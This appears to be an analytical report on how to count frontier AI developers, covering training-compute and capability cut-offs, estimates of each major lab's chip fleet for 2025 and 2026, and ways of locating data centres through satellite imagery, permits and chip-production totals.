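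One of their assumptions is how much of the year's compute for training released models goes to the largest training run. This share limits how many developers can train at that scale: at 50% there can be at most two, and at 5% at most 20. The actual share fell from 46% in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, to about 10% in 2024, so the maximum rose from two developers to about ten. Kumar and Manning expect more developers at the largest scales and chose assumptions for 2025 to 2028 that reflect this, so their forecast already assumes some of this growth and isn't evidence for it.

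Epoch AI instead projects spending on the chips for the largest training run and converts that into FLOP using trends in chip prices and training times. It then estimates the compute of other notable models from how far such models have historically fallen below the largest. By 2030, its median scenario has a $200 billion computing cluster and 235 models above 10^26 FLOP, up from a few in 2025. The total is 61 in the conservative scenario, where spending stalls at $30 billion per cluster, and 528 in the aggressive one, where the largest cluster costs about $1 trillion.

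The scenarios also differ in how many new models come within a factor of ten of the largest training run in 2030: three, 11 or 56. These figures are more useful than the totals for counting developers, because in the conservative scenario only one or two developers keep up the spending, even though dozens of models are above the threshold.

The two forecasts agree closely for the end of 2026. Kumar and Manning expected 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by then, with a range of 12 to 38, and Epoch expected about 30. But both extrapolate from the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate data. Every observed count from 2020 to 2023 fell within the 90% range of Kumar and Manning's model, but they had fitted the model to data from those years. In a fairer test, they estimated 23 models above 10^25 FLOP for 2024, and Epoch had found 24. Even there,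 Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model to match the data.

Some evidence since then suggests slower growth, at least in what outsiders can see. In its median scenario, Epoch assumes that the number of notable models with a compute estimate grows by 18% a year. Stanford HAI counted 119 notable models for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025, though late additions will raise the most recent figures.

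The largest known training run has barely grown either. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. In September 2026 Epoch AI still put the record at about 5 × 10^26, for xAI's Grok 4. At the 4.6-fold annual growth in its median scenario, the largest run would have grown roughly tenfold in that time.

Either growth in training runs has slowed, or the companies with the largest runs no longer disclose enough to estimate their compute. There is some evidence for both. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it shifted effort to post-training. The decline in disclosure is well documented. If it is the main cause, the number of models known to be above 10^26 FLOP could level off while the true number keeps rising.

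### Using capability as the cut-off

A capability cut-off doesn't require estimating compute. It is based on how well a developer's best model performs and how far it trails the leading model. Single benchmarks are too narrow for this and soon become too easy, so analysts combine many of them into an index.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150. In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the top two models were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The cut-off for counting a developer as frontier can be a number of points below the leading model, or a number of months since the leading model at the time had the same score. A lag in months is easier to interpret and doesn't depend on how the scale is built.

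Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a lag of one month corresponds roughly to a little over one point. This conversion is unreliable over short periods. Epoch AI reports that the four-month lag of open-weight models in 2026 corresponds to an average gap of 8 points, which would take about seven months to close at 14 points a year. Both figures can be right if the highest score rose faster than usual in 2026, or in sudden jumps, but then a cut-off of six months and one of 7 points would produce different lists.

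Whether Chinese developers count as frontier developers depends on the cut-off. Every model at the top of the ECI since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to 14 months. A six-month cut-off would have included China's best developer some of the time, while the Frontier Model Forum's twelve-month cut-off would have included it most of the time.

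The lag also depends on the skill tested. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, a longer lag than in general capability. The best of them was GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI. A government that counts developers because it worries about cyberattacks might reasonably use the cybersecurity figure.

New entrants can appear on a capability list within days of a release. On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up that was not on the mid-2025 compute list, announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) reported that, of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the benchmarks, so the results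 probably overstate how good the model is. Still, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5, one of the strongest American models, on a third of them, which puts it near the frontier by any reasonable rule.

Capability scores have margins of error too. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 144.6 on the ECI, with a 90% range of 142.6 to 147.3. That range is almost 5 points wide, or about four months of progress at the usual rate, the same as the average open-weight lag. In November 2026 Epoch changed the statistical model behind the index to give better-founded uncertainty estimates and allow direct comparisons between models. This should help with close cases, but a rule that separates developers by a month or two would still be largely arbitrary.

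Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the leading models as "nearly indistinguishable" and warns that benchmarks are saturating, with the top models getting almost everything right. It also reports that independent tests do not always confirm developers' own results. Both problems tend to inflate a count of frontier developers, because easy tests produce similar scores and generous self-assessments raise a developer's ranking.

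### Where compute and capability diverge

Training compute used to be a good stand-in for capability because nearly all of it went into pretraining. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of the total, according to an article by Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind, a company the thresholds affect. Reinforcement learning has since weakened the link. OpenAI's o1 was probably based on GPT-4o, and the extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Yet o1 answered 77% of questions correctly on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 48% for GPT-4o.

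Letting a model work longer on each question has a similar effect, and it adds nothing to the training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that normally requires 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model makes many attempts or reasons at greater length. The ratio will vary by task, but the extra work clearly reduces the training needed. The paper also cites four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for reaching frontier capability below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, expanding a trained model, and using extra compute when the model runs. A developer could use these techniques to stay off a compute-based list.

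Distillation is the hardest case for a count. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", which takes far less compute than training from scratch. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Epoch AI points out that current rules usually count only the student's training, although the teacher largely determines what the student can learn.

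When the same developer owns both the teacher and the student, counting the teacher solves the problem. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from Behemoth, and Behemoth's estimated 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP puts Meta on the list however much compute the smaller models used. This works only if outsiders know that the teacher exists.

Deciding whether to count a developer is harder when its model was trained on the output of another company's model. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write much of the training material for its small model phi-4. A company that relied much more heavily on this method could score near the frontier without ever having done a large training run. It would count as a frontier developer under a capability cut-off but not under a compute cut-off. It should probably count for monitoring, since its model can do the same damage as any other with the same abilities. It matters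 less for an agreement to slow down frontier training, because a company that depends on other developers' models will find it hard to get ahead of them.

Despite these problems, compute has advantages over capability scores. A developer has to allocate it before training starts, an auditor can check it afterwards, and the unit is the same for every company. A model's abilities are known only after someone has tested it. Epoch AI therefore suggests using compute to choose which models to examine more closely, and judging their capability by other means. A similar approach suits a count of developers. Any organisation that passes either cut-off goes on a provisional list, and whoever keeps the list then checks those that pass only one.

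### Models that never appear

In 2025, Epoch AI thought that the largest models were generally public and that most of the models missing from its database were smaller ones. This is a reasonable assumption about companies that need customers, but a lab that uses its best model only for its own research has less reason to announce it.

The serious omissions from a count of developers are organisations that have released nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence in its early days or a secret government programme. A hidden model from a company like OpenAI or Google has little effect on the count, because the company is already on the list for its earlier releases.

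Released models also show only part of what the known developers do. The training-compute figure covers only the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though its new flagship model in 2025 took less compute to train than the previous one.

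## Estimating the compute each developer uses

The size of a developer's computing fleet reflects work that a list of released models leaves out, including experiments, abandoned models and answering customers' queries. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so outsiders estimate the fleet's size from data on chip sales, electricity and finances. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) makes these estimates for individual developers, using two datasets that Epoch AI released earlier that year, one of chips sold and one of chips owned.

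### From chips sold to chips owned

Chip makers do not consistently publish how many AI chips they sell. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's and AMD's sales by dividing the revenue in their earnings reports among chip types, then using average prices to convert dollars into chips. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total AI chip sales at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put them at roughly 20 million by the end of 2025.

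A single assumption can change these totals substantially. Epoch AI estimates sales of Google's TPU chips partly from the assumed profit margins of Broadcom, Google's partner in producing them. When Epoch AI lowered those margins, its estimate of the TPUs' computing power rose by 36%. The estimated number of chips rose by only about 5%, but more of them were recent, faster models.

The next step is to divide the chips among their owners. Nvidia says that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its four or five largest customers, the hyperscalers Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI divides that half using analysts' estimates, which for 2024 gave Microsoft about 21% of the total, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each. It then compares the result with each company's reported investment. Keeping Meta's share at 11% for 2025 would have meant that Nvidia chips made up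 a shrinking part of Meta's investment during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%.

Large buyers also pay less per chip. If hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, then compared with the average buyer they receive:

chips per dollar = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

A buyer with half the market and a 10% discount gets about 6% more chips for the same money (0.95 ÷ 0.90). This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the analysts' share estimates.

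Counting errors can affect the estimates more than the discount does. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other". The mistake had inflated the world total by 5%, or around 1 million H100e, which is more than SpaceXAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

### Why ownership misleads

Epoch AI records rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. A list of the largest owners at the end of 2025 therefore starts with Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon and leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which rented nearly all of their compute. The list also includes CoreWeave, a company that specialises in renting out AI chips, which had about 781,000 H100e in operation at that point, more than the median estimate for SpaceXAI.

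Google owns much more compute than its AI developer, Google DeepMind, uses. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google owns around 25% of all the AI compute sold since 2022, about three quarters of it in TPUs. That was roughly 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, almost three times what OpenAI used. But about half of Google's machine-learning compute served its cloud business, and part of the rest ran advertising, search and other products. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind had slightly under half of the total, which would be about as much as OpenAI had.

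Owned chips also take time to start running. CoreWeave told investors in 2025 that its hardware began earning revenue about three months after delivery. If the whole industry had taken that long, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would have been running. A six-month lag would lower that to 12 million. With either lag, Epoch AI thinks the five developers it tracks probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

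Until SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major specialist AI developer that owned most of the chips it used. SpaceX now also rents out compute, so chip ownership will become a less reliable guide to how much compute SpaceXAI uses. It will become a more reliable guide for Anthropic, which has ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom. Epoch AI expects about 600,000 of these chips to be delivered in 2026, or 10% to 20% of that year's TPU production.

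### OpenAI's fleet, from its power supply

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its year-by-year capacity as electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Converting these figures into a number of chips requires knowing what the gigawatts measure, which chips they power and how much electricity each chip needs.

Data-centre companies usually quote IT power, which covers chips, servers and network equipment. Facility power is higher because it also includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI's published figure of 1,900 megawatts meant IT power. If it meant facility power, IT power was lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. After allowing for this, for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's figure, Epoch AI's median estimate is 1,950 megawatts of IT power.

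OpenAI relied mainly on Nvidia chips, which it reportedly rented on long contracts. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year contained the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling outside China about three months earlier. The mix matters because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but is 2.53 times as fast. A megawatt can therefore power about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal about 1,210 H100s.

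If OpenAI had used only H100s, 1,950 megawatts would have powered about 1.3 million H100 equivalents. With only GB200s, the total would have been about 2.4 million. Epoch AI's estimated mix of chips gives 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

CoreWeave's accounts provide a check on the wattage. In 2024 the company added 197,000 chips, almost all of them H100s or the similar H200s, and 290 megawatts of power. That comes to 1,472 watts per chip, within 2% of the figure in the OpenAI estimate.

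A developer's total compute can also be estimated from its spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates the rate of spending at the end of 2025 and divides it by rental prices at the time, which gives 1.64 million H100e, 6% less than the power method. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, when spending gives 506,000 H100e and power gives 384,000.

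The power and spending estimates for 2025 are also not fully independent. Epoch AI reads the 1.9 gigawatts as IT power partly because that fits the spending estimate better. Reading it as facility power could have lowered the power-based estimate by up to 30%, to little more than a million H100e. Nvidia's annual report offers some outside support for a large figure. It attributes a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue, through cloud providers, to one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself.

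### Anthropic's fleet, from its cloud bill

There is no power figure for Anthropic at the end of 2024, so Epoch AI relies on spending alone. The technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic's cloud bill was $2.5 billion for 2024 and $6.8 billion for 2025.

Estimating Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2024 requires its rate of spending at that time. Dividing the full 2024 bill by the price of compute would give the average fleet for the year, which was smaller than the December fleet because Anthropic was growing quickly. A smooth growth curve through the 2024 and 2025 totals puts the year-end rate at about $4 billion a year. Epoch AI uses a lower median of $3.58 billion because it thinks growth probably accelerated during 2025, which would mean spending was lower when the year began.

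For the price, it takes $1.95 per H100e-hour. One-year rentals of H100s had fallen from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024, and Anthropic probably paid less because it signed longer contracts and used cheaper chips from Amazon and Google. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

cost of one H100e for a year = $1.95 × 8,760 ≈ $17,100

Anthropic's fleet = $3.58 billion ÷ $17,100 ≈ 209,000 H100e

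The 90% interval runs from 145,000 to 298,000 H100e. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about the hourly price. The same spending would have paid for about 272,000 H100e at $1.50 an hour and about 163,000 at $2.50. If Epoch AI had used the $2.5 billion bill for the whole of 2024 instead of the year-end spending rate, its estimate would have been about 146,000.

### When power and spending disagree

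Two sources on the size of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 conflict. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, from the newsletter Key Context, describes a memo it obtained in which OpenAI told investors that it estimated Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's own 1.9. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud spending for 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's.

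The memo's figure for Anthropic's capacity is well above the estimate based on spending, and OpenAI's motives don't explain the gap. OpenAI was trying to persuade investors that Anthropic was falling behind, which would have led it to understate Anthropic's capacity, so correcting for that bias would widen the gap.

Epoch AI offers several possible explanations. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year and so paid for it for only a few months. Its chips may have been cheaper, because many were Amazon's Trainium chips or Google's TPUs. They may also have done less computing per megawatt than OpenAI's, in which case comparing power would overstate Anthropic's compute relative to OpenAI's. Or the two figures may follow different accounting rules.

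Differences in chip efficiency explain only a little of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 chips made up about half of Anthropic's fleet by power. They provide about 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for Anthropic's Nvidia and Google chips. The whole fleet averages about 865 H100e per megawatt, so the median estimate of 1,377 megawatts is equivalent to 1.19 million H100e. That is 68% of OpenAI's total, still far above 42%.

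Assuming both fleets grew at the same pace during the year, cheaper chips could explain the rest only if Anthropic paid nearly 40% less per H100e than OpenAI did. A discount that large is hard to attribute to the choice of chips alone. Growth late in the year is a plausible part of the explanation. Anthropic reportedly spent around $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $12 billion, compared with the $6.8 billion it spent in 2025. OpenAI was growing quickly too, so late growth helps explain the gap only to the extent that the two companies' growth paths differed.

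Evidence from individual sites also favours the higher estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Project Rainier, the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably also used a smaller Amazon site in Mississippi, and it rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere. Epoch AI therefore bases its estimate on the memo's power figure, with a wide interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million H100e.

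### Laboratories inside larger companies

For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the problem is to decide how much of the parent company's compute goes to frontier AI. Epoch AI starts with Google's 4.98 million H100e and estimates that 69% of it was running at the end of 2025, or 3.42 million. It then splits the running chips into a cloud half and an internal half:

DeepMind's share = (50% × 35%) + (50% × 57%) = 46%

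The cloud half counts toward the estimate because business customers use DeepMind's Gemini models through Google Cloud. The estimate is 1.58 million H100e, with an interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million.

The finance chief of Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed the 50-50 split, but Epoch AI acknowledges that the 35% and 57% are educated guesses. Epoch AI has some evidence that DeepMind's share is large. In 2025 Alphabet spent $16.76 billion on "Alphabet-level activities", which are mostly shared AI research but also include legal costs and philanthropy. By comparison, OpenAI's research and development expenses that year were about $19 billion. The research firm SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute. If that estimate and Google's 50-50 split are both correct, only 10% is left for Gemini's consumer products, advertising, search and everything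 else outside the cloud business, so at least one of them is probably wrong or measures something different.

At Meta, the main competing use for chips is the recommender system, which chooses posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had 1.72 million H100e running and that 52% of this capacity went to Meta Superintelligence Labs. Adding a small allowance for rented chips gives an estimate of 996,000 H100e for the lab, with an interval of 606,000 to 1.64 million.

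Meta's statements hardly narrow that range. In early 2025 it said that most of its investment that year would go to its core business rather than generative AI, but the core business also needs buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of Meta's investment went to AI and the core business took 51% of the total, recommender systems would have received only 30% of the AI investment. Epoch AI calls its own range "vibe-sy", and the other evidence includes SemiAnalysis's figure of roughly half and some offhand remarks on a podcast.

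SpaceXAI's compute is easier to estimate because most of its chips are in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and SpaceX has disclosed many details about them. Colossus 1 had 200,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 30,000 newer Blackwell chips. The first phase of Colossus 2 added 110,000 GB200s, bringing the total for both sites to 554,000 H100e. Epoch AI adds between 30,000 and 120,000 H100e for rented chips and smaller sites, and assumes a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's second phase was already running. Its methodology page gives a median of 635,000 H100e, while its launch announcement gave 615,000 and a lower range.

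The table brings the five estimates together, using the methodology page's figures.

| Developer | Starting point | Main uncertainty | Median, end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own power figures | Meaning of the gigawatts, mix of chips | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | Chips Google owns | DeepMind's share | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
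| Anthropic | A rival's power estimate | Accuracy of that estimate | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Chips Meta owns | Share used by recommender systems | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | Two known data centres | Timing of Colossus 2's second phase | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

The uncertainty is large enough to change how many developers a regulator would count. If the threshold had been one million H100e at the end of 2025, three developers would qualify based on the median estimates, and Meta Superintelligence Labs would fall short by 4,000 H100e. Two would qualify at the bottom of their intervals (OpenAI and Google DeepMind), and four at the top. All five would comfortably pass a threshold of 500,000 H100e.

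However, Epoch AI chose these five developers before estimating their compute, so the dataset shows how they rank and confirms that each has a large fleet, but it cannot rule out a sixth such developer.

### The 2026 figures

The users dataset describes December 2025 but appeared in September 2026, when much had changed. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That is close to $40 billion a year, not far below the $50 billion that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said his company would spend in 2026. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

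Converting the new spending into chips is harder than it was for 2024, because prices now vary widely between contracts. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from Anthropic's stock-market prospectus that compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. The higher price helped push Anthropic into an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. The company has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it for compute and infrastructure, partly to replace the expensive short-term capacity.

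In a recent contract, Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026. Epoch AI presumes that these are Blackwell chips equivalent to around 280,000 H100s, which would make the price about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour. It had assumed a lower price, $1.20 to $1.50, for Meta's rented compute at the end of 2025.

At $1.34 an hour, the median in the Meta estimate, $40 billion a year would pay for 3.4 million H100e. At $4.50 an hour, it would pay for only 1 million, which is less than Anthropic probably had at the end of 2025. Anthropic has both old and new contracts, so the true figure must be between these two, but spending alone isn't enough to determine it.

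Forecasts based on power don't agree much more closely. In its memo, OpenAI predicted that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026. By May, according to Epoch AI, some third parties expected Anthropic and OpenAI to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each. The memo's figure is lower here, as one would expect from a competitor.

SpaceXAI's position changed the most. By mid-2026 the two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100e, but in May SpaceX had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI estimates that this left SpaceXAI with around 1.1 million H100e, before the deal with Google reduced that by another 280,000.

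A cut-off based on a fixed number of chips soon becomes outdated because supply is growing so quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs with a combined capacity of 2 million H100e, more than the capacity of OpenAI's entire fleet nine months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

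### Biases in the estimates

Most of the evidence comes from companies that chose to reveal it or from people who leaked it. OpenAI published its power figures voluntarily and used them to impress investors. The spending figures for 2024 and 2025 come largely from press reports. Securities filings should improve the evidence, because SpaceX and Anthropic have had to publish details that private companies can withhold. But SpaceX's prospectus combines cloud computing with other infrastructure costs and includes the social network X in the company's AI segment.

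The boundary of frontier AI is also unclear inside large companies, and Epoch AI has no firm rule for whether to count video or image models. This affects estimates for Google and Meta much more than those for Anthropic and OpenAI, which use nearly all their compute for general-purpose models.

Estimates are also hard to compare because developers account differently for the compute used to serve their models through cloud companies. When a business uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon, Anthropic pays for the compute and books the full revenue. Microsoft, by contrast, paid for the compute when its customers used OpenAI models in 2025, and OpenAI received 20% of the revenue. Epoch AI follows the companies' accounting, so its figure for Anthropic includes this compute and its figure for OpenAI probably leaves it out.

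Whether to count such compute affects how far apart the two companies appear. Epoch AI estimates that it made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total and would add up to about 25% to OpenAI's. Anthropic's fleet is 68% as large as OpenAI's under the published figures, which include it only for Anthropic. The ratio is about 61% if both exclude it and about 55% if both include it at the high estimate. Excluding it makes more sense for a study of who could launch a large training run, because developers may be unable to redirect those chips to research.

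A developer may use only part of its compute to build models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. The number of chips a developer has therefore reflects its commercial success as well as its research effort, and a developer with no products could match the research capacity of a rival with twice as many chips.

H100e compares chips by their rated speed on 8-bit operations. Epoch AI points out that chips also differ in memory, data transfer speed and software reliability, and that the conversion is most accurate for training. Running AI agents depends more on memory and communication between chips than training does. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by Epoch AI's new index of inference performance, while rated 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. Two developers with the same H100e could therefore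 serve very different numbers of customers. The estimates also count all chips available to a developer as used, even if some are idle.

The largest gap in coverage is China. The users dataset has no estimate for any Chinese developer, and the ownership data put all Chinese companies into one category. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers had officially bought about 400,000 H100e of Nvidia chips since 2022. Smugglers brought in another 300,000 to 1.6 million in 2024 and 2025. Together that is 0.7 to 2 million H100e for the whole country, comparable to OpenAI alone. China also has chips made by Huawei, which this total excludes. Some Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres abroad, which the ownership data list under the cloud company.

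Nobody has published the information needed to divide this compute among DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and the rest, so a list based on known compute would miss developers that are easy to identify with a capability test. Compute is also an imperfect guide to capability among the five, which Epoch AI describes as probably having the most compute but not necessarily the best models.

Microsoft and Amazon are the other likely omissions. Both train large models, and Epoch AI says it knows little about the scale of these efforts, which may by now have a great deal of compute. Microsoft accounts for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue and Meta for about 13%. If Meta owned 1.84 million H100e of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025, Microsoft would have owned around 3 million in proportion to its share. Most of that serves cloud customers, including OpenAI, but a fifth of it would give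 Microsoft's own laboratory about as much compute as SpaceXAI.

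## Finding data centres and undeclared projects

A developer that has released no model and signed no commitment still needs a building, a power supply and cooling equipment for its chips, and the companies that provide them keep records. For its fleet estimates, Epoch AI starts with a named developer and works out how many chips it uses. Anyone searching for undeclared projects has to start with the hardware and work out who is using it.

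### Locating a site

Epoch AI learns of most new data centres through company announcements, news reports, social media and commercial databases, and then looks for them in satellite images. When Epoch AI's staff read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found several large buildings and identified them by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. Staff also find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of a Meta data centre in the New Albany Business Park.

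From above, a data centre can resemble a warehouse or a factory, so analysts look for three features together. The first is cooling units, usually boxes with fans on top, which stand around the building or on its roof because AI chips produce so much heat. The second is rows of diesel generators alongside the building for backup power. The third is a nearby substation, because almost every site eventually connects to the grid.

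Permits give details that images don't show. An American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its backup diesel generators, and the application lists their number and capacity. It may also include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak power demand, but it increasingly falls short at the largest sites, so an estimate of a site's size based only on its generators can be too low.

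Grid operators and builders publish useful figures too. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported large new connections in 2024, many of them for data centres. Crusoe, which is building OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, disclosed the site's power capacity and number of chips in its annual impact report.

Outsiders can repeat only part of this work. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists points out that Epoch AI has made its method public but does not explain in detail how to read the images. SemiAnalysis sells its own satellite-based model to companies.

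### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. A cooling unit's capacity depends on its type and on the number and size of its fans. One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts.

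Most estimates are less precise. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure, even after Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same data. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Analysts first estimated the power of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of its size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

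Several independent sources make an estimate much more reliable. Epoch AI has six for Abilene. They put each building's total power at between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Dividing by 1.4, its usual allowance for cooling and other overheads at sites not run by the big cloud companies, leaves about 105 megawatts for the servers. That would power about 50,000 GB200 chips, or 127,000 H100e. Eight such buildings would have 1.02 million H100e, which is Epoch AI's figure for the campus.

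### How much of the world the datasets cover

Epoch AI's database launched with 13 American sites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. It now has 96, with a total of 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana has the most power, at 1,037 megawatts, while SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity, equivalent to 1.11 million H100 chips.

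To estimate coverage, Epoch AI compares the computing capacity at the sites it tracks with its estimate of all the AI chips sold. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that these sites held 46% of the world's deployed AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because both numbers are estimates. Coverage is best in the United States and worst for sites under 100 megawatts, which Epoch AI thinks could add up to a significant amount of compute.

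An older dataset shows how much less analysts find when they rely on announcements. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) searched the web for every AI supercomputer with at least 1% of the performance of the leading one at the time. They found 501 dating from 2019 to early 2025 and 225 from before 2019. They analysed 470 after removing planned systems, possible duplicates and doubtful cases.

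Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, based on four comparisons:

| Compared with | Share found |
|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 9% to 13% |
| Chips that eight large companies reportedly held | 14% to 16% |
| A market research firm's total for China | 10% to 20% |
| Systems behind the 25 largest known training runs | About half |

Coverage ranged from 43% of Meta's reported chips to 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. Nvidia's customers often announce their purchases, while Google has little reason to publicise chips it makes for itself. Chinese companies may also keep quiet to avoid attention from American regulators.

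The comparison with training runs is the most relevant for counting developers. The 25 runs came from 13 developers. For four of them, Anthropic, Zhipu AI, ByteDance and Aramco, the dataset contained no supercomputer matching any of their runs. For another three, Google, Inflection AI and the start-up Reka, it contained a match only because the developer had described the training run. An analyst working from hardware alone would therefore have found six of the 13 developers, two of them through unconfirmed matches.

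Epoch AI's newer database would do better, but it often lacks information on who uses a site and how much of it they use. The discoveries it describes were also new sites of familiar companies. For someone looking for an overlooked developer, the most interesting entries are big sites without an obvious user. DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia is the fifth largest by power, at 473 megawatts, and Epoch AI's summary names an owner for the four larger sites but not for this one. Its tenants may well be ordinary cloud customers, but they would be worth identifying.

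### Chips sold minus chips found

Only a few companies can make the parts of an advanced AI chip, so an analyst can estimate total chip production. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and just three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Subtracting the chips whose owners are known from total production gives a rough upper limit on how many undeclared projects could own.

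Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's figures. They call the units "chips", but the figures match Epoch AI's totals in H100e.

| | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Produced | 20.2 |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 |
| Remainder | 4.5 |
| of which attributed to China as a whole | 1.1 |
| of which other owners | 3.4 |

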